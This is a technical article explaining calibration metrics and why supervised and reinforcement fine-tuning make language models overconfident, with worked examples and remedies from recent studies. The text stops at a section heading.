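# Overconfidence in fine-tuned language models and uncertainty estimates in sequential decision-making

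## What does it mean for a fine-tuned model to be overconfident?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts missing or upcoming words well. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples from a specific task, such as answering exam questions, screening posts or choosing moves in a game. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses a correct answer for every example. It adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss −log p_θ(ĉ | x), where x is the input and ĉ is the correct answer. This loss falls as the probability of the correct answer rises. Another kind of fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning to reward the model's own sampled answers when a check finds them correct.

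A fine-tuned model is overconfident when the probabilities it assigns to its answers are higher, on average, than the share of those answers that are correct. People and programs use these probabilities to decide whether to accept an answer, check it or pass the question to someone else, so they accept too many wrong answers when the model is overconfident. Developers seldom publish this comparison. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of capability and safety benchmarks but no measurement of whether confidence matched accuracy.

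### From a prompt to a probability for each option

The simplest case is a model that picks from a short, fixed list. In *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Using Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models* (2024), Shoaeinaeini and Harrison fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, small by current standards, to advise an agent in a gridworld, a toy environment of square cells. The agent has to pick up a key, open a door and walk to a goal. At each step, the model receives a text with the agent's position and direction, what is in front of it, where the key and door are, and the current mission. It then picks one of five actions: turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up the key, or open the door.

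For each option the network computes a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the K logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose four options have logits 3, 1, 0.5 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.79, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, so the model picks the first with a confidence of 0.79. If every logit is doubled, the first option still has the highest probability, so accuracy doesn't change, but confidence rises to 0.97. Training can therefore change confidence and accuracy separately.

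Multiple-choice questions work the same way in models that generate text. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the experimenter takes the model's logits for A, B, C and D as the next token (a word or piece of a word) and normalizes them over the four letters. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure, the probability of the token that states the decision, after any reasoning the model has written.

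Small details of the prompt affect these numbers. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared putting the space between "Answer:" and the letter at the end of the prompt with making it part of the answer token. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, making the space part of the answer token cut the calibration error of the pretrained Gemma 3 4B from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage points.

### Probabilities and stated confidence

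One can also ask a model to state how sure it is, for example "80%". This stated (or verbalized) confidence is itself generated text, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the token probability of the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) measured both on the same questions. Stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability. Gemma-3-4B answered about 16% of the questions correctly, and its calibration error was 0.50 using token probability and 0.78 using stated confidence.

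The token probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the prompt that precedes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held each answer and its correctness label constant and changed only the text before the answer when measuring its probability, across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets. The answers' average probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence figure. The token probability was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The same model with the same answers can therefore appear underconfident or overconfident depending on the prompt. These were short free-text answers, and a fixed list of options leaves less room for such swings, but anyone claiming that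 a model is overconfident still needs to specify which confidence measure they used and which prompt preceded the answer.

First-token probabilities can also mislead in models trained to follow instructions. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the answer the model went on to write and found that the two often disagree. A model may begin with "Sure" or with a refusal, and the probabilities of A to D at that position then apply to a reply the model was not about to write. Here, "confidence" without a qualifier means the probability of the chosen option, and it is only worth measuring where the model does answer with that option.

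### Calibration and its error

A model is calibrated when its confidence can be taken at face value: of the answers given with confidence 0.8, about 80% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. No finite test can check this exactly, because hardly any two predictions share the same confidence to the last decimal. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by how many predictions each bin holds:

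$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here n is the number of predictions, M the number of bins and B_m the set of predictions in bin m.

Suppose a model makes 100 predictions. It assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 of them, and 48 of those are right. It assigns a confidence of 0.65 to the other 40, and 24 of those are right.

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
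|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.65 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. The model's average confidence is 0.83 and its accuracy is 0.72, so it is overconfident by 0.11. This matches the ECE only because the model is overconfident in both bins. ECE uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows the direction, as does a reliability diagram, which plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Overconfident bins fall below the diagonal.

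*Mind the Gap* compares pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU. With the space left in the prompt, Mistral 7B's score barely changed after tuning, from 60.17% to 59.70%, but its ECE rose from 1.40 to 12.83 percentage points. Gemma 3 4B's ECE rose from 7.40 to 20.34. The Llama 3.1 models changed much less, with the 8B version going from 2.58 to 4.19. Instruction tuning combines several training steps, so we can't tell from these pairs which step raised ECE. By contrast, Yaldiz and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on decision tasks lowered the ECE of every Qwen3 model they started from.

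### What the bins do to the number

ECE depends on how the predictions are grouped. If 32 of the 40 answers at confidence 0.65 in the example were right instead, the model would be overconfident by 0.15 in one group and underconfident by 0.15 in the other, and the ECE with two bins would be 0.15. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, the errors would nearly cancel. Average confidence would be 0.83 and accuracy 0.80, giving an ECE of 0.03.

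Too many bins cause the opposite problem, an ECE that is too high. If a perfectly calibrated model's confidences all lie close to 0.72 and every prediction has its own bin, each bin has an accuracy of either 0 or 1, and the ECE is about 0.40 even though the model has no calibration error. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) confirmed on image classifiers that the binned estimate can exceed the true error, and that bins with equal numbers of predictions generally distort it less than bins of equal width. For a squared version of the measure, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias disappears only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of predictions. Overconfident models make the problem worse because most of their predictions fall into the top one or two bins, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out, and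 those bins then determine nearly the whole score.

The choice of ECE estimator matters more in some comparisons than in others. When Kim and Kang switched estimators, their comparison of stated and token confidence moved by 0.005 to 0.027, whereas changing the text in front of the answer moved it by 0.287. A difference of one or two points between two methods measured with different bins is weak evidence, but a difference of twenty points would probably remain under any reasonable choice of bins.

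### A calibrated model that cannot tell right from wrong

If we replace the confidence of each of the original 100 predictions, 72 of which were right, with 0.72, all the predictions fall into one bin with confidence 0.72 and accuracy 0.72, so the ECE is zero. The model is then perfectly calibrated on these data, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

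What it lacks is discrimination, the ability of an uncertainty measure to rank wrong outputs as more uncertain than right ones. Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, draw the same line between relative confidence, which only has to order the answers, and absolute confidence, which has to match a frequency. The standard measure of ranking is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output has a higher uncertainty u than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half:

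$$\text{AUROC} = P(u_{\text{wrong}} > u_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(u_{\text{wrong}} = u_{\text{right}})$$

A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.72 scores 0.5. For the original confidences, pairing each of the 72 right answers with each of the 28 wrong ones gives 2,016 pairs. In 768 of them the right answer has confidence 0.95 and the wrong one 0.65. Another 960 are ties, which count as half. The score is therefore (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, so the badly calibrated model is slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

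Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If every right answer has confidence 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, the AUROC is 1, but the ECE with ten equal-width bins is about 0.27. Any change that preserves the order of the confidences, such as adding the same amount to each, leaves AUROC unchanged. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider it the less useful measure for deployment. This seems right when someone has to weigh the probability against a cost, but less so when a supervisor has time to review only the twenty most doubtful actions out of a hundred, because only the order matters then.

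The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence p_i and the outcome y_i, coded 1 for right and 0 for wrong:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting the true probabilities, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It also doesn't require bins. The original example scores 0.2065 and the constant prediction of 0.72 scores 0.2016, so the uninformative model does slightly better by this measure.

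This happens because the Brier score equals a base-rate term, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) recount this decomposition from the weather-forecasting literature in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In the example, the three terms are 0.2016, 0.0145 and 0.0096, so the penalty outweighs the credit. Correcting the two confidences to 0.80 and 0.60 removes the penalty and lowers the score to 0.192, better than either. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) cautions for this reason that a proper scoring rule does not measure calibration directly. The Brier score can improve through better calibration, better discrimination or simply a more accurate model.

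### Entropy and its scale

Everything so far has used the probability of the chosen option alone. Entropy uses the whole distribution. For probabilities p₁, …, p_K it is

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

with an option of probability zero contributing nothing. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K options are equally likely. For five actions and natural logarithms that maximum is 1.61. (With base-2 logarithms it would be 2.32.) Many experimenters divide by log K so that the result runs from 0 to 1. Part of the entropy may reflect ambiguity in the task and part gaps in what the model has learned, and the single number does not separate them.

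The simpler alternative is one minus the top probability. Here are both measures for some distributions over five actions:

| Probabilities of the five actions | 1 − top probability | Entropy | Entropy ÷ log 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| 0.62, 0.38, 0, 0, 0 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| 0.62, 0.095, 0.095, 0.095, 0.095 | 0.38 | 1.19 | 0.74 |
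| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

The columns are on different scales. With five options, one minus the top probability cannot exceed 0.80, even when the model has no preference. A rule that flags every action with uncertainty above 0.5 flags one row of the table by this measure, four by raw entropy and two by scaled entropy. The measures can also rank cases differently. An even split between two actions is more uncertain than the fourth row by top probability but clearly less uncertain by entropy.

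Shoaeinaeini and Harrison give an example from their gridworld in which the fine-tuned model wrongly advised the agent to turn right. Entropy put the uncertainty of this advice at 67%, above their threshold of 50%, while one minus the top probability put it at 38%. Both figures come from the same distribution, with a top probability of 0.62, and they would differ in much the same way if the advice had been correct, so the example doesn't show that entropy is better at detecting errors. The figures also don't establish which entropy was used. A value of 0.67 fits scaled entropy with the remaining 0.38 spread over three other actions, but it also fits raw entropy with nearly all of the 0.38 on one other action. Comparing two measures at a fixed threshold is fair only if both produce equally many false alarms on correct actions.

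ECE has the same problem. Entropy is not a probability of being wrong, so computing an ECE from it requires treating something like one minus the entropy as a confidence, as Shoaeinaeini and Harrison do. When the top probability is high, one minus the scaled entropy is usually lower (0.86 instead of 0.96 in the first row). For an overconfident model, a lower number is closer to the accuracy, so the ECE improves only because the scale changed. AUROC avoids this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

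### When one choice leads to the next

A decision problem is sequential when each action changes the situation for the next one. An exam is not sequential in this sense, because a wrong answer to the third question does not alter the fourth. The usual formal description of a sequential problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how an action leads from one state to the next, a reward, and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones. A trajectory is the full series of actions and observations in one attempt. In the gridworld, an agent that turns the wrong way faces a different cell at the next step, so the model receives a different prompt. One bad move may require only one extra turn to correct, or it may lead into positions that the training examples hardly covered.

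The definitions above are hard to apply here because they all need each prediction to be labelled right or wrong. In the gridworld, the standard reward arrives only when the agent reaches the goal, so a single move along the way has no such label. Shoaeinaeini and Harrison write that without a dataset of correct answers, calibration is impossible to evaluate for an agent that learns this way. They still report ECE and Brier scores, counting a move as correct when it matches that of an oracle, a program that supplies one optimal action for every state. This method can count an optimal move as wrong, since two different moves can lie on equally short routes.

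Larger tasks have no oracle, so an agent that searches a collection of documents may find out ten steps later whether its first query was any good, or may never find out. Lin and colleagues note that whether a step achieved its purpose can depend on what happens afterwards, and that someone has to define success for a step before computing its calibration. They also show that confidence can be calibrated at every step and still give the wrong probability for the whole task.

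## Why does supervised fine-tuning raise confidence faster than accuracy?

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the labelling problem of sequential tasks because every training example comes with an answer that counts as correct. The cross-entropy loss on that answer is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to it. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest probability. Once it does, accuracy on that example can't improve, but the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. Training therefore continues to raise confidence after accuracy has stopped rising.

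### Training past the right answer

With only two options, confidence depends on a single number, the log-odds z, which is the difference between the two logits:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A confidence of 0.90 corresponds to log-odds of 2.20. Doubling them to 4.39 leaves the same option on top and raises the confidence to 0.988. With natural logarithms, the losses are:

| | Log-odds 2.20 | Log-odds 4.39 |
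|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Loss if the answer is right | 0.105 | 0.012 |
| Loss if the answer is wrong | 2.30 | 4.41 |

Suppose the model answers every training example correctly with a confidence of 0.90. Doubling the log-odds raises its confidence to about 0.988 and cuts its training loss by almost nine tenths, so training pushes confidence up. Now suppose the model also gets 90% of new questions right with a confidence of 0.90, so it starts out calibrated. After the doubling it still gets 90% right, but its ECE is 0.088 and its average loss on the new questions has risen from 0.33 to 0.45. The doubling would lower the loss on new questions only if the model got more than about 96% of them right.

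Confidence keeps rising after the model gets the answer right because the slope of the loss never reaches zero. For a right answer, the slope with respect to the log-odds is −(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence. This is −0.10 at a confidence of 0.90 and −0.012 at 0.988. If training changed the log-odds directly, in small steps proportional to this slope, going from 0.90 to 0.988 would take about seven times as many steps as going from 0.50 to 0.90, so most of the training on such an example would come after the model had the answer right.

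The model uses the same weights for new questions as for training examples, so a change that widens the gaps between logits on the training examples tends to widen them on new questions too, including those where the top option is wrong.

A model's loss on new questions can rise without the model ranking the answer options any worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes this in the pretraining of ordinary language models, whose scores on multiple-choice tests kept improving after their validation loss (the loss on text held back from training) began to rise. The validation loss depends on the probability of the correct text itself, while the test score depends on how that probability compares with those of the other options. The gap between the correct option and the others was still growing. A developer who saves the most accurate version of a model can therefore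 end up with a more overconfident model than one who stops training when the validation loss is lowest.

### Why more fresh data would help

Cross-entropy does not favour overconfidence in itself. Take a group of questions that look identical to the model, in which the first of two options is right in a share q of cases. The expected loss from giving that option probability p is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

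which is lowest at p = q. The general version, which *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) sets out, is that the expected cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they match. A model that minimized the loss over unlimited data, representative of its later use, would reproduce the true frequencies and be calibrated.

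A fine-tuning set is finite, and a model with billions of weights can distinguish every question in it. Each training question then acts as its own group in which one answer is always right, so the loss is lowest at p = 1. Fresh data would correct this because it would include similar questions with different answers, and each confident mistake would add 4.41 to the loss instead of 2.30. Repeated passes over the same questions (epochs) provide no such correction once the model has fitted them all, which happens sooner with a smaller set.

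More data does not always solve the problem. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports fine-tuning runs in which accuracy on test questions stayed stable while perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose rapidly. This pattern came with worse calibration and was common at every dataset size and model size studied. The learning rate (the size of each training step) and the number of epochs (passes over the data) influenced it. A larger dataset gives less protection if developers still train on it for many epochs.

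Labels that allow only one correct action also widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose turning left and turning right are equally good in some gridworld position. If the training data contained both choices equally often, the model would minimise its loss by giving each a probability of 0.5, but if the label is always "turn left", it minimises its loss by giving that action a probability of 1. In a new position where the model can't predict which of two good moves is the label, it may still choose one with a confidence of 0.99, even though it would match the label only about half the time.

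### Ten epochs with Mistral-7B

In *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, Balabanov and Linander (2024) tracked Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, as they fine-tuned it. They used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained model and trains a small set of added weights, here about 3.4 million. They trained on multiple-choice questions from three datasets and computed the loss only on the answer token.

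| Question set | Training questions | Validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 9,741 | 1,221 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 3,077 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics (STEM) | 430 | 3,153 |

They trained for ten epochs, with smaller steps than Xi Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph had used for the first LoRA ensembles in 2023, and added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. The validation loss still started to rise after a couple of epochs. On CommonsenseQA, it was lowest at epoch 3. Accuracy did not drop considerably afterwards, but ECE kept increasing, as the two-option example predicts. Because the settings were cautious, overly aggressive training is unlikely to be the cause.

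Balabanov and Linander also trained five adapters for each question set and averaged their predictions. On CommonsenseQA, validation loss rose much less in the later epochs for the average of five than for a single adapter. The adapters had become confident in different answers, so averaging lowered the confidence on questions where they disagreed. On the two MMLU sets, one adapter and five performed about the same. Balabanov and Linander attribute this to having only a few hundred training questions, which the adapters overfitted before they could learn anything general.

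They then examined two measures of uncertainty on each question, the entropy of the averaged prediction and mutual information. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the individual adapters. It is close to zero when the adapters give the same probabilities, even if they are all unsure, and high when each is confident in a different answer. They treated mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned and which more data could reduce. They counted the rest of the entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the task.

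When the adapters trained on CommonsenseQA answered MMLU questions at epoch 3, a large fraction of their wrong STEM answers had high entropy and low mutual information, meaning that the adapters made similar, uncertain predictions. By epoch 6, mutual information had risen more for wrong STEM answers than for right ones. On the social science questions, entropy fell between epochs 3 and 6, and the adapters gave confident wrong answers. A supervisor using an entropy threshold chosen at epoch 3 would therefore have caught fewer of these errors at epoch 6.

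Strangely, the adapters trained on STEM were more uncertain about new STEM questions than about the two kinds of question they had not been trained on. Balabanov and Linander measured this with AUROC, which they used here to test whether uncertainty separates one question set from another, not right answers from wrong ones. The values were below 0.5. They hypothesize that STEM questions are inherently hard for this kind of model to learn, but 430 training questions may have been too few, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

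### Questions the model could already answer

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) later investigated which training examples cause the problem. Before fine-tuning Llama 3 8B, they asked it each training question from OpenBookQA, a science question set, several times. They labelled the questions it could already answer as known and the rest as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on six sets of equal size, ranging from all unknown questions to all known ones.

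Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data increased, and replacing a fifth of the unknown questions with known ones was enough to harm it. When the model was trained on known questions, test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept rising, whereas the two rose together with unknown questions. The model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and its wrong answers. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in calibration with three other models, on mathematical and medical questions, and when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter.

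This follows from the loss. The model can gain little accuracy on known questions, so nearly all the effect of training on them is to raise its confidence. On unknown questions, training first has to change which answer the model ranks highest. The experiment doesn't show that overlap with the pretraining data is itself the cause, because the known questions are also the easy ones, and easy questions would have the same effect even if the model hadn't seen the facts before. The distinction may not matter much when choosing training data, but deleting known questions was an unreliable remedy. Removing a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another science question set, and worsened it on OpenBookQA.

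Larger models trained on more text can already answer more of the questions in any fine-tuning set, so this cause of overconfidence should become more common. Wang and colleagues also make this argument, though they tested no models with more than 13 billion parameters.

Models that go through several stages of training may also be overconfident for other reasons. *BaseCal* (2026) lists four causes proposed in earlier research: overlap between fine-tuning and pretraining data, the loss of pretrained abilities during fine-tuning, biased reward models, and a collapse of the model's output onto a few preferred answers. The last two concern training on human preferences, not supervised fine-tuning. The chat format does not seem to explain the overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions,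 asking for confidence in three ways, and found the tuned versions significantly worse calibrated with or without the chat format. Like the instruction-tuning results in *Mind the Gap*, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised stage.

### When fine-tuning improves calibration

Supervised fine-tuning does not always make calibration worse. Yaldiz and colleagues saw it lower the ECE of their Qwen3 models. *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning* (Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo, 2024; later at ICLR 2026) reports results that differed between two question sets, CoQA, which contains questions about a passage of text, and TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions. Krishnan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 models with LoRA for three epochs on a fifth of each set and tested them on the rest. The last row for each model uses their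 own loss, explained later.

| Model and training | CoQA accuracy | CoQA ECE | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 0.835 | 0.056 | 0.705 | 0.230 |
| 7B, standard loss | 0.925 | 0.034 | 0.653 | 0.241 |
| 7B, uncertainty-aware loss | 0.926 | 0.009 | 0.711 | 0.209 |
| 13B, pretrained | 0.855 | 0.056 | 0.761 | 0.213 |
| 13B, standard loss | 0.941 | 0.032 | 0.697 | 0.224 |
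| 13B, uncertainty-aware loss | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.771 | 0.137 |

Standard fine-tuning lowered ECE on CoQA, where it raised accuracy by about nine percentage points, and raised ECE slightly on TriviaQA, where accuracy fell. The four comparisons are consistent with the mechanism, though four is a small number. Accuracy can catch up with confidence when a model still has a lot to learn about a task, but further training mostly adds confidence if the model has little left to learn or learns the wrong thing. Whether fine-tuning raises or lowers ECE should therefore depend on where the model starts and how long it is trained.

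*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tests how fine-tuning affects how well confidence scores rank outputs by quality. Its measure, which it calls "calibration", is the prediction-rejection ratio. This is how much the average quality of the outputs improves when one discards the least confident ones first, compared with a perfect ordering. The study covers six models, three tasks (translation, question answering and mathematics) and twelve confidence scores. Of the 216 combinations, fine-tuning made 112 worse and 104 better, with 43 and 47 of these changes statistically significant. The ratio can't show whether confidence is too high on average, although the mixed results look like stronger evidence that the direction is unpredictable.

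The counts are also questionable because, in all 18 combinations of model and task, the results for average token probability and average token entropy are nearly equal in size but opposite in sign, for example 0.209 and −0.208 for one model on translation. High probability usually goes with low entropy, so we would expect this pattern if the entropy scores had not been reversed before the comparison. A real improvement in ranking would then count as better for one score and worse for the other. This may explain much of the nearly even split, which is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning improves or harms the ranking about equally often.

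The study's analysis of individual outputs found that fine-tuning tends to make scores based on token probability overconfident, and that these scores partly reflect how closely an output resembles the training data, regardless of its quality. Before fine-tuning, one model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a score of 0.39. After fine-tuning, it gave the opposite answer with a score of 0.70.

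### Changing the updates or the loss

If overconfidence comes from continuing to train on answers the model already gets right, one possible remedy is to skip those updates. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models for Uncertainty Quantification*, Somers and Kim (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU questions, updating the weights only when the model did not know an answer well enough. They reasoned that seeing a fact repeatedly does not make it more correct. Compared with the original model, a control with ordinary fine-tuning became more overconfident, which supports the account above, while the model with selective updates became more underconfident.

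Such a rule may well make the model underconfident. If training stops at a confidence of 0.80 for each question and the model is right on 90% of similar questions, it will be underconfident by 0.10. Somers and Kim point out that the experimental model's confidence scores were spread more evenly, which makes them easier to correct afterwards. Underconfidence is also a problem because a supervisor who reviews every answer below some confidence threshold will spend time on more correct ones.

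Wang and colleagues continue to train on known questions but limit the rise in confidence. Their method, CogCalib, treats a question as known when its loss is below a threshold that they update during training. For these questions only, they add a penalty on high confidence to the loss. One version uses label smoothing, which changes the target for the correct answer from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K and the target for each other option from 0 to ε/K, where K is the number of options. With five options and ε = 0.1, the targets are 0.92 and 0.02, so the loss is lowest when the model's confidence in the correct answer is 0.92.

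With this version, the ECE of Llama 3 8B on five question sets fell from 9.5–20.5 percentage points to 2.0–8.9, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Applying the penalty to all questions, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy. The gains were smaller on questions unlike the training data. After training on OpenBookQA, ECE on MMLU psychology questions fell from 23.4 to 14.8 points, which is still a large error.

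Wang and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which divides all logits after training by one number fitted on separate questions. This only lowered ECE to between 7.7 and 15.4 points on the same five sets. If fine-tuning stretched all the logits by a common factor, as in the two-option example, dividing by that factor should have removed most of the error. The stretch probably varies from question to question, although a poor fit could also explain the result, since one set had only 80 questions for fitting.

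Penalizing confidence everywhere has other drawbacks. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a plain reward for entropy in models trained to reason step by step. A low weight barely changed entropy, while a weight of 0.08 or more could push some token distributions close to uniform and destabilize training. An intermediate weight of 0.06 did not reliably improve performance. The study was about reasoning performance, not calibration, but its results are a reason to be selective about where to add uncertainty. A method called IB-EDL instead penalizes confidence that rests on irrelevant information. MCML (2025), the Munich research centre whose members developed it, claims it reduces overconfidence by about 70% compared with normal fine-tuning.

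Training mainly on unknown facts could also make a model less able to say when it doesn't know something. *Don't Make It Up* argues that ordinary fine-tuning on new facts can do this by shifting the internal activity on which that ability depends. Wang and colleagues measured the probabilities of answers, not whether a model admits ignorance, so their results don't contradict this argument. A model could improve on their measure and still make up answers more often.

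Krishnan and colleagues replace the loss itself. At each position in the training text, they check whether the model's most probable token matches the reference. Let C be the set of positions where it does and W the set where it does not, P_i the probability of the top token at position i, and H_i the entropy there. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} P_i\,\log\tanh(H_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}(1-P_i)\,\log\bigl(1-\tanh(H_i)\bigr)$$

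Tanh converts entropy to a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-option case, the loss for a wrong token is 1.04 at a confidence of 0.90 and 2.69 at 0.988, while the loss for a right token is 0.038 and 0.001. Standard cross-entropy also penalizes confident errors more, but minimizing it raises the probability of the reference token. With the tanh-based loss, the model can also reduce the penalty for an error by spreading its probability over more tokens, which directly trains it to be unsure where it is wrong.

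Compared with standard fine-tuning, the new loss cut the ECE on CoQA by more than two thirds for both models, with accuracy at least as high. Token entropy also separated right from wrong answers better. For the 7B model, its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.70 on CoQA, and from 0.72 to 0.83 when the model trained on CoQA answered TriviaQA questions. On TriviaQA itself, the 7B model's ECE fell only from 0.241 to 0.209.

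With the uncertainty-aware loss, a model can only learn uncertainty from the mistakes it makes during training. If it predicts every training token correctly, W is empty, and the remaining term is lowest when every probability is 1, just as with cross-entropy. Krishnan and colleagues trained for three epochs and adjusted fewer than 1% of the weights, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. Training for longer on a few hundred examples could bring the overconfidence back.

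## Does reinforcement learning leave a model more overconfident than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own sampled answers. A program checks each answer, and training raises the probability of the answers that pass. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the probability the model assigned to the answer.

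### How the two objectives differ

Take a group of two-option questions that look identical to the model, where option A is right 70% of the time. If the model answers A with probability π and B otherwise, its expected reward is

$$0.7\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi) = 0.3 + 0.4\,\pi$$

The reward increases linearly with π, so it is highest at π = 1. The log loss used in supervised fine-tuning is lowest at π = 0.7, the true frequency.

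| Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | 1.39 |

A model that always answers A gets as many of these questions right as possible, but its confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0.7, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.30.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, give a general version of the argument. The expected reward is the total probability of all correct responses, so a model can maximize it only by putting no probability on wrong ones. The model can put all its probability on one correct response or split it among several, so their claim that every optimum puts it all on one is too strong.

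Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. Lowering its confidence in those cases would reduce its log loss. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They argue that training on log loss should find the adjustments that are easy to learn. Under a correctness reward, lowering the confidence would not increase the reward.

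The contrast disappears once the model has memorized its training questions, because both objectives then push confidence towards 1.

A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to each question and computes an advantage for each response i from its reward r_i:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training then raises the probability of every token in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it in those with a negative advantage. If 24 of 32 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. A question stops affecting the model only when its sampled responses are all right or all wrong, because every advantage is then zero.

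### Three models trained both ways

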